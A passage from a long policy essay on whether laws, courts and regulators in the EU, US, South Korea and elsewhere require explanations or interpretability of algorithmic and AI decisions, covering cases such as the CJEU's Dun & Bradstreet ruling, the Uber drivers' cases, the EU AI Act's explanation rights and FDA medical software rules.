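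A company does not meet its duty to explain an algorithm by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because the customer couldn't make sense of either one. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended this kind of explanation in another 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, written with Chris Russell. As the title indicates, nobody has to understand the model to produce an explanation that meets the Court's test.

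The Court did not say which change the company should describe, and usually there are several. Take the lender from the previous section, which calculates

risk score = 2 × (card use, in tens of percent) + 3 × (number of recent inquiries)

and approves scores up to 16. It refused an applicant who used 80% of her card limits and had four recent inquiries. If her inquiries stayed the same, she would have needed to use only 20% of her limits:

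2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 16

If her card use stayed the same, she would have needed no recent inquiries at all:

2 × 8 + 3 × 0 = 16

Both statements are true, and so is the milder one that 50% and two inquiries would have been enough. The first could lead her to pay off more debt than she can afford, and the second to stop applying for credit for a while. A company that picks one of them has given her an accurate explanation, but perhaps not the most useful one. When a model has hundreds of inputs, there are an enormous number of possible explanations.

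The word "actually" in the judgment is more demanding because it requires the explanation to be faithful, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues matters legally. A credit agency that uses Shapley values to tell people how their income affected their score may be describing something its neural network didn't do. However, the CJEU did not set out a test for faithfulness, and a customer who receives a well-written false explanation has no obvious way to find out that it is false.

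Companies usually keep such explanations vague to protect trade secrets. Austrian law allowed them to refuse access as a rule if it would endanger a business secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning that the customer is not present. This is sensible because it lets someone independent compare the explanation with the model. But it requires an authority with the time and expertise to do so, and a customer persistent enough to take the case that far. The customer in this case waited more than five years after winning in Austria for the CJEU's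 ruling.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola had tested the same rights in the Netherlands two years earlier. Uber had cut off some drivers' access to its app, and so their income, because it suspected them of fraud. Others wanted to know how the companies' systems assigned rides, set fares and rated drivers. Uber said the fraud decisions weren't solely automated because employees reviewed the suspected fraud.

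On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases largely in the drivers' favour. It found that the human review at Uber was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The court ordered Uber to explain automated decisions about dismissals, fares and the allocation of rides. Ola had to explain, among other things, the scores it used to estimate how likely drivers were to commit fraud. The judges did not accept trade secrecy as a general reason for refusing to explain.

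In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber still hadn't properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. No similar ruling is publicly known against Ola, which closed its UK business, where the drivers had worked, in 2024.

These penalties clearly show effective demand for an explanation. But like the German fines for unexplained credit card refusals, they are poor evidence that anyone needed to understand a complex model. Uber's employees could presumably have told a dismissed driver which trips looked fraudulent and why.

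### How often anyone enforces these rights

In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection think tank, published a review of how courts and authorities had applied the GDPR to automated decisions. It covered 19 court rulings and more than 50 documents from data protection authorities, in 18 European countries and the UK. Some of those documents were opinions or general guidance rather than enforcement decisions, so the number of firms that courts and authorities had disciplined was well below 70. By then, European authorities had issued roughly a thousand GDPR fines for breaches of all kinds.

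FPF found that courts and authorities often protected people by applying the GDPR's general requirements, such as fairness and transparency, even where Article 22 did not cover the decision. A count of Article 22 cases would therefore miss some of the enforcement. For example, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024, partly for failing to tell its riders properly how its systems managed them. Both cases involved many other breaches, so it is impossible to say how much of either fine was for the missing explanations.

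Enforcement also depends heavily on people who complain. OQ and the Viennese customer each pursued their cases for years, and the drivers had help from a union and a campaign group. Most applicants who are refused a phone contract will not do as much. Firms may also have answered many requests without any dispute, so the small number of cases doesn't show whether most explanations are good.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

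The European Commission wants to relax Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 set of proposals to simplify EU digital law, would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which firms may make them. A firm could also automate a decision about a contract even if an employee could have made it just as well.

Member states have resisted the change to Article 22. The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes on AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The existing article remains in force because the European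 Parliament must still settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council.

Another Commission proposal, which could matter more in practice, would let firms refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. According to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki (2026) cites in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the proposals would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work, which an employer might call a purpose other than data protection. People could then still have a legal right to an explanation but find it harder to use.

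### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds two duties for providers, the companies that supply systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, they must make a system transparent enough for its deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output.

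Someone can interpret a system's output without the model itself being interpretable. A loan officer interprets a score of 640 correctly if she knows that it means an 8% chance of default and that the model is unreliable for recent immigrants, even if she doesn't know how the model arrived at the score. Article 13 doesn't specify how much transparency is sufficient. It requires the instructions to describe explanatory features only "where applicable", so the instructions for a system without such features need not describe any. The article also gives the loan applicant no information, since the instructions go to the bank.

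Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

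This right covers some people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. It covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits, except critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover AI in products such as medical devices, so a patient can't use it to ask why a diagnostic system missed her tumour. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

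The deployer does not have to explain much. A bank could tell an applicant that a model's score decided whether an employee looked at her file, that the score was too low, and that her debts and short employment history were the main elements of the refusal. The wording does not require the bank to describe how the model combined her debts and employment history. The GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, requires more when the decision is fully automated.

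### Which dates the Omnibus moved

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It postponed the main duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities that firms need were not ready. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the old and new dates.

| | Original date | Date now |
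|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not delay it. Of the rules on high-risk systems, the Omnibus delayed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm White & Case stresses in its summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the delay does not extend to other duties that concern high-risk systems.

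It is doubtful whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but legislators postponed the part of Chapter III that contains Article 6, the rule that makes a credit model high-risk. A bank can therefore argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. Even if the applicant is right, the bank may not have the information it needs, because Article 13 doesn't require its supplier to provide it until December 2027.

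The rules for existing systems could postpone the right much further. For a high-risk system already on the market when the relevant part of Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could argue that it never has to explain the model's role under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The rules give firms a reason to keep old models, though a credit model that nobody significantly changes will eventually predict badly enough to need replacing.

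The penalty for breaching Article 86 is also uncertain. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act's general list of breaches that carry that fine does not include Article 86. Member states can set their own penalties for other breaches, and some may set low ones.

### South Korea, California and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its general principles entitle affected people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Because of that qualification, companies may have to explain the least about their most opaque systems, whereas a company in the EU can't use complexity as an excuse. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan applicants,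 must have a plan for explaining results, the main criteria and, in outline, the training data. A company that neglects the duty to explain risks a fine mainly if it also ignores an order to correct the failure. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A person will be able to ask for enough information about a system's logic to understand how it processed her data and produced its output about her. The rules cover decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and finance, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them by having an employee make the decision, provided the employee knows how to interpret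 the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. That exception requires more understanding from the employee than many laws do, though compliance will be hard to check. Companies can also withhold trade secrets. Much of the data that banks hold falls outside California's privacy law, so many people refused loans will still depend on the federal notice.

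Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Legislators had first delayed its start from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit against the law, the state's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it that summer while replacement legislation was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

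Colorado's new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact. Morrison Foerster describes the remaining approach as disclosure-based. The law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers, so an employee's sign-off does not automatically exempt a company, though it might in California. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) reports that companies will have to explain adverse outcomes within 30 days. The level of detail required depends partly on rules the attorney general must adopt by the day the law takes effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

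Under pressure from industry, Colorado's legislators dropped the duties that would have made companies examine how their systems treat different groups, but kept a duty to explain individual results. Explanation requirements are politically easier to defend, perhaps because they cost companies less.

### Whether any of these laws demands interpretability

These laws require reasons that an ordinary person can follow, but none of them bans models whose inner workings people can't understand. Under the CJEU's ruling on formulas, a company would break the law if it sent a customer its whole complicated model and nothing else, even if the model were perfectly interpretable. A company with an opaque model could comply by truthfully telling the customer what change in her data would have altered the result.

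European law could still lead to a demand for interpretability indirectly. A company has to explain what it actually did, however complex its system is. If a court found that a credit agency's explanations didn't match the behaviour of its neural network, the agency would have to find a better way to explain its decisions or use a simpler model. This would come close to the rule that Rudin wants, at least for decisions that a machine makes alone. But someone would have to check the explanations against the model. The published cases have mostly concerned companies that explained too little, which is much easier to prove than that an explanation is false.

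SCHUFA has gone further than any of these laws requires. In 2025 it announced a new consumer score based on twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that people can look up and add up themselves. This is an inherently interpretable model in one of the most important uses of scoring in Europe. The defeat at the CJEU was not the only pressure on the agency, which consumer groups and the press had criticized for years. But a company that has to explain millions of scores, and may have to defend any of them in court, has a practical reason to prefer an interpretable model.

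## How courts have treated opaque systems under other law

Many people who challenge a computer's output have no statutory right to an explanation. Judges must then decide whether the system's opacity is unlawful under broader rules, such as the constitutional right to a fair procedure or the rules on what evidence a jury may hear.

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated to understand. If the complaint would disappear once the owner gave a competent expert the code, the data and the model, the problem is secrecy, and solving it takes a court order rather than interpretability research. Nearly all the cases courts have decided are about secrecy.

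### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2016, Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress in standardised tests. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that teachers could lose their jobs because of their scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores and refused to disclose its algorithms to the teachers or the district, according to the court opinion that Ravitch (2017) quotes.

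In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge dealt with accuracy and secrecy separately. He rejected the teachers' argument that their scores were too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone, because the US Constitution lets governments use blunt tools if they have a rational purpose. But he allowed a trial on the teachers' complaint that they could not check their scores. A teacher facing dismissal must have a fair chance to contest it, and she can't find a typing error or a bug in a calculation she isn't allowed to see. The judge was therefore stricter about secrecy than about poor results, the opposite of what we would expect if only results mattered.

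Disclosure would have answered most of this complaint, but each value-added score is relative to other teachers' results, so an error in one can affect the rest. As a simplified example, suppose three classes improve by 10, 12 and 14 points. The average is 12, so their teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If the third class actually improved by only 8 points, the average falls to 10 and the scores become 0, +2 and −2. The first teacher is no longer below average, though her own class's result hasn't changed. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for the whole analysis again and might change everyone else's.

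The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of value-added scores that nobody could verify. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and create a panel to advise on evaluation, according to the teachers' union AFT. According to a statement that Ravitch published after the settlement, the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. The court's demand had a practical effect, but a contractor might have satisfied it by sharing a model that was still complicated.

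### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise be entitled to care in an institution, and it used a formula to set each person's budget. When the state drastically cut budgets, it said the reasons were trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that sued the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The group won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas, and an appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015.

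The state's notices were also inadequate. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes the judge's finding that they listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying which combination actually had. He ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Idaho's residents thus won something like the reasons that US lenders must give, though no statute required them.

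Once the formula was public, its faults were easy to understand, and the residents had the evidence they needed to defeat it. The state had built the formula from past records but had discarded about two thirds of them because of errors and data that made no sense. In March 2016 the court ruled that the system "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports.

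The settlement lets residents copy their assessments, including the assessor's scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Idaho then considered a replacement tool whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports. The state missed deadlines in 2020 and 2022 for a fair new system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who helps carry out a settlement, to speed up the process.

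### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands and school posts in Italy

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different agencies and flag people who might be committing tax or benefit fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model. In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the court was not persuaded that the model had to stay secret, and that people under suspicion could hardly challenge an investigation without information about the model.

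The government described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of data, while its opponents suspected something closer to machine learning. The court said it couldn't tell who was right because the government hadn't disclosed the model. It also objected to the large amount of data involved and the lack of other safeguards, so we don't know whether it would have accepted a transparent SyRI. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using the system in 2019.

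Italian judges have said more about what a public authority must disclose. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. In two rulings in 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, allowed public authorities to use algorithms if people can find out who designed them, how they reach decisions, and which data and priorities they use. An authority must also be able to translate the technical formula into the legal rule it applies. The court ruled against the ministry and said that suppliers of such software can't rely on trade secrecy.

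Read strictly, the Italian test requires interpretability, because nobody can translate the parameters of a large neural network into a legal rule. But the ministry's algorithm applied criteria that officials had chosen in advance, so the judges did not have to decide how the test applies to a model that learns its own criteria.

### A sentencing score and DNA software

American criminal courts have tolerated more secrecy. In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after referring to his COMPAS score, which indicated a high risk of reoffending. The company that sells COMPAS would not disclose how the software weighs its inputs. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record for mistakes, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

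The court did bar judges from making a score the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required the report they receive to include warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have cast doubt on its fairness to minorities. These warnings may make judges more cautious, but a defendant who finds no mistakes on his form still can't tell whether his score is wrong. If Rudin is right that COMPAS would be interpretable once published, this too was a problem of secrecy.

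Courts have disagreed about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from several people mixed together in one sample. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the DNA data if an unrelated person did instead)

In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that a trial court could admit the result of a DNA-analysis program even though the defence had not received its source code. The program had calculated a likelihood ratio of 5.88 billion for DNA on the cord used to strangle a murder victim, and the defendant, John Wakefield, wanted the code so that he could challenge that figure. The program had passed validation studies, scientists in the field generally accepted it, and the defence had been able to question its developer at the trial.

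A New Jersey appeals court had ruled the other way in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It ordered access to TrueAllele's code, subject to confidentiality, so that the defence could challenge the program's reliability before the trial court decided whether to admit the results. The prosecution had argued that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court still granted access, partly because examining the code of other DNA programs had revealed errors.

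Both courts were asking whether the program was reliable. Validation studies can estimate its error rate on samples like those tested, but they may miss a bug that appears only with an unusual mixture. An expert who reads the code might find the bug but wouldn't learn the error rate. The case for access is therefore strong when people wrote the program's rules, but weaker for a neural network, whose parameters even an expert can't simply read.

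### A model that nobody could explain

No court is publicly known to have ruled against the use of a model on the grounds that nobody could explain it even with full access. In the closest cases, someone had failed to find out or record information that others could have supplied.

The closest a court has come to rejecting a system's output because the system was opaque may be *State v. Puloka* (2024), in which a judge in Washington state excluded a mobile phone video that the defence in a murder trial had enhanced with AI. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the judge objected to the tool's "opaque methods" for filling them in. But the defence expert also didn't know what videos the developers had used for training, and specialists in forensic video had neither reviewed nor accepted the technique. A judge might well admit the output of an equally opaque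 tool that had passed independent tests.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules for US federal courts, discusses several other cases, including *Matter of Weber*. A financial expert in that case had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had typed, name the chatbot's sources or explain how it worked. The New York court asked Copilot the same question several times and got a different figure each time. The figures differed by less than 0.5%, but the court still had no evidence that Copilot was reliable.

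In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, an expert used two commercial tools to value patents. The court rejected his use of one because he couldn't explain how it calculated its scores. He understood how the other worked, but the court rejected his use of it too, because he had given its factors equal weight without any reason to think they measured a patent's value.

In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man jailed in St. Louis after a false facial recognition match complained that the police had searched a database made up largely of people of colour with traffic tickets, and that nobody had trained the officers to use the software. The court let his claim about the lack of training go ahead. Facial recognition usually relies on neural networks, so the case should have been a better test of how courts treat complex systems, but he didn't need to know anything about the network to pursue this claim.

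Courts sometimes accept a simple test in place of an explanation of how a system works. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and followed it to the home of a man accused of stealing mail. She couldn't explain how it worked, but she had first tested it on an envelope to her brother, which arrived. An appeals court found this sufficient. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, thinks this was enough only because the applicable rule sets such a low standard.

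### Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Workday

Patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth, which they say used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care after hospital stays. The remaining case is mainly a contract dispute over the insurer's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors. The order, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), also gives the patients access to records of the insurer's internal AI review board. But UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, rules, data and medical guidelines, which the judge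 did not think relevant to the contract claims. The patients can try to prove that nH Predict replaced their doctors without knowing how it calculated its predictions, though they would need more information if they had to prove that those predictions were medically wrong. The case was still in progress in September, when the court gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

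In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates against them. One was rejected at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. Much of the case rests on disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended it. The applicants need to compare outcomes between groups to prove this, so they could win without anyone explaining how the software works.

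However, outcome data can be secret too. On 29 May 2026 the court refused to make Workday produce its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday also doesn't have to hand over data on its customers' applicants, because its contracts say the customers own that data. The ruling should worry people who think results matter more than explanations, because a company that keeps its model secret, tests it through its lawyers and leaves the data with its customers makes both harder to scrutinize. The case continues, and in July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that had allowed age discrimination claims to proceed.

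### The proposed rule on AI evidence

US federal courts already require expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. The requirement may not apply when someone who isn't an expert presents a computer's output, such as a technician who ran a facial recognition search without knowing how the system works. Proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025, is meant to close this gap by applying the same four conditions that human experts must meet. The evidence must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

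The committee revised the draft after two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The revised draft would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof.

Under the accompanying note, this apparent demand for explanation is a test of reliability. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't proved the method reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. A neural network that nobody can interpret could therefore meet the standard if someone had tested it properly.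 The note also directs judges to consider whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the process works.

Feigenson and Carney, in an article quoted in the committee's papers, defend testing as a substitute for explanation. They borrow a question from two AI researchers, who ask whether we would rather trust an untried aircraft with a detailed account of why it is safe or one that has completed 100 flights without such an account. Most people would pick the second. But an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing on each flight would still have almost a 5% chance of completing 100, so courts would need far more tests than that, on cases similar to the one before them. Feigenson and Carney concede that nobody seems to have published tests of generative AI that would satisfy a court.

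Rule 707 may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Any version was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). By early November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the wider project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

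The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Hearsay rules generally bar witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Bellin would apply the same rules to what an AI told them and use the existing exceptions to decide what to admit. The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which is impossible with a machine. Neither approach requires a court to exclude evidence just because nobody can interpret the system that produced it.

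### What courts have required in practice

Courts have mostly asked for disclosure when a public authority used a secret system against someone, and for validation when a party offered a program's output as evidence. Idaho's residents also won reasons for the decisions in their individual cases. Only the Italian rulings come close to requiring an explanation of how a system works, and they concerned an algorithm whose rules officials already knew.

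After these rulings, Houston stopped dismissing teachers over scores they couldn't check, Idaho could no longer use its formula, and the Netherlands gave up SyRI. But all three were government systems, and the constitutional and human rights arguments that succeeded against them are much harder to use against a private company. The rulings also offer little guidance on models that remain opaque after full disclosure. Judges deciding on such a model will probably ask how well it performs in tests, because they already know how to assess that kind of evidence.

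## What safety regulators and frontier AI laws ask for

Safety regulators can keep an opaque AI system off the market, whereas courts usually deal with one after it has harmed someone. In medicine and transport, where any bar on unexplainable AI should be easiest to see, regulators mostly ask for test results, monitoring and a company that takes responsibility. The two partial exceptions are that some medical software can skip US review if doctors can check the reasons for its advice, and that European aviation officials have proposed explainability requirements. The new laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, don't require anyone to understand how a model works.

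### How medical AI reaches the US market

Most medical AI in the US goes through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. New kinds of device need more evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician also reading the image. When the agency announced its decision, it cited a study of 900 patients in which the device correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without.

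Many devices reach the market with much less evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the public records of all 903 AI devices the FDA had listed by August 2024. The records reported that 56% of the devices had a clinical performance study and 24% had none. Only 12 of the studies were randomised. London's comparison with medicines therefore overstates the rigour of the current system, since few of these devices have been through anything like a drug trial.

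*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) reports that audits have also found gaps in the public summaries' information on patients' demographics, model development and clinical validation. Its examples do not include missing explanations of outputs. That makes it hard to say how many devices offer any explanation, and suggests that auditors have worried more about other omissions.

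The FDA asks for a kind of transparency that opaque devices can provide. The guiding principles it published in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, so a company that can't state the logic can still supply the rest. Many imaging tools also outline the area that looks suspicious. A radiologist can examine that area without knowing how the software found it, much as the Norwegian clinicians replayed parts of a video.

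Opacity has evidently not kept AI out of American medicine, but it may matter more for generative AI, on which the FDA is still forming a policy. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 about the technology's "unique risks" and its promise for patient care.

### Advice that a doctor can check

One US law does attach a consequence to whether people can understand medical software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions:

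- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result.
- It supports a professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A company whose software fails the fourth condition can still sell it, but only as a medical device, which mainly requires showing that it works. In effect, Congress has let some companies choose between explaining their software to doctors and proving its performance to a regulator.

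To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that a company identify the inputs, describe the data behind the software and report the results of clinical studies. The software should also warn the doctor about missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. All this should be in plain language, "regardless of the complexity of the software", even if the company regards its methods as secret.

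Most of these recommendations are for documentation, which a company could write for a neural network that nobody can interpret. In a more demanding passage, the FDA says it will help doctors if they understand how the logic was applied to the individual patient, for instance by seeing the patient's details matched to a practice guideline. Such an explanation could have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia project. A doctor told only that a model considered asthma has no reason to object, but she would probably be alarmed to see that asthma had lowered the predicted risk. However, the FDA presents this as an aid to understanding, and its recommendations aren't binding.

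The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version had attracted criticism. In that version, the FDA asked for a summary of the logic or methods behind a recommendation. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods but apparently need not. A company might say that it used machine learning, describe the data and the studies, and argue that this is enough.

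The revision also relaxed the third condition. The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a doctor only a single recommendation. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor's review is therefore now the main safeguard for some products that the FDA would previously have expected to examine.

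Companies that sell software for emergencies have to go through FDA device regulation, however well they can explain their models. In the FDA's examples, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside device regulation, but the same tool is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review notes that, under new wording, the FDA will consider both the urgency of the decision and how automated the software is. The agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people have no time to consider anything else.

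Avoiding FDA review saves time and money, so the exemption gives companies a reason to build software that doctors can check. This is a kind of effective demand, although companies decide for themselves whether they qualify and the FDA may never check their decision. But software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if anyone could understand its model. About three quarters of the 903 devices were in radiology, so for most of today's medical AI, better explanations would not remove the need for FDA review.

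### The label that hospitals are losing

Another US rule required information about clinical algorithms whether or not the FDA had reviewed them. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. The California Attorney General (2026) likened them to a nutrition label. The rule required documentation rather than interpretability, since a nurse could read all 31 attributes without learning why an alert had gone off for her patient.

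Even this requirement will end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished it in October, along with the duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the whole rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

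Most commenters opposed the change. Some said the labels were for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, which is a good answer to the complaint that doctors didn't read them. ONC gave way on many of its other proposals but still removed the labels. It had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Hospitals that want the information will now have to ask for it in their contracts, and those contracts should be good evidence of how much they value it.

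Meanwhile, another part of the same government department was finding problems by checking results. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and after human review the figure was 84%. Reviewers therefore approved this share of the requests that the AI had not:

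(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

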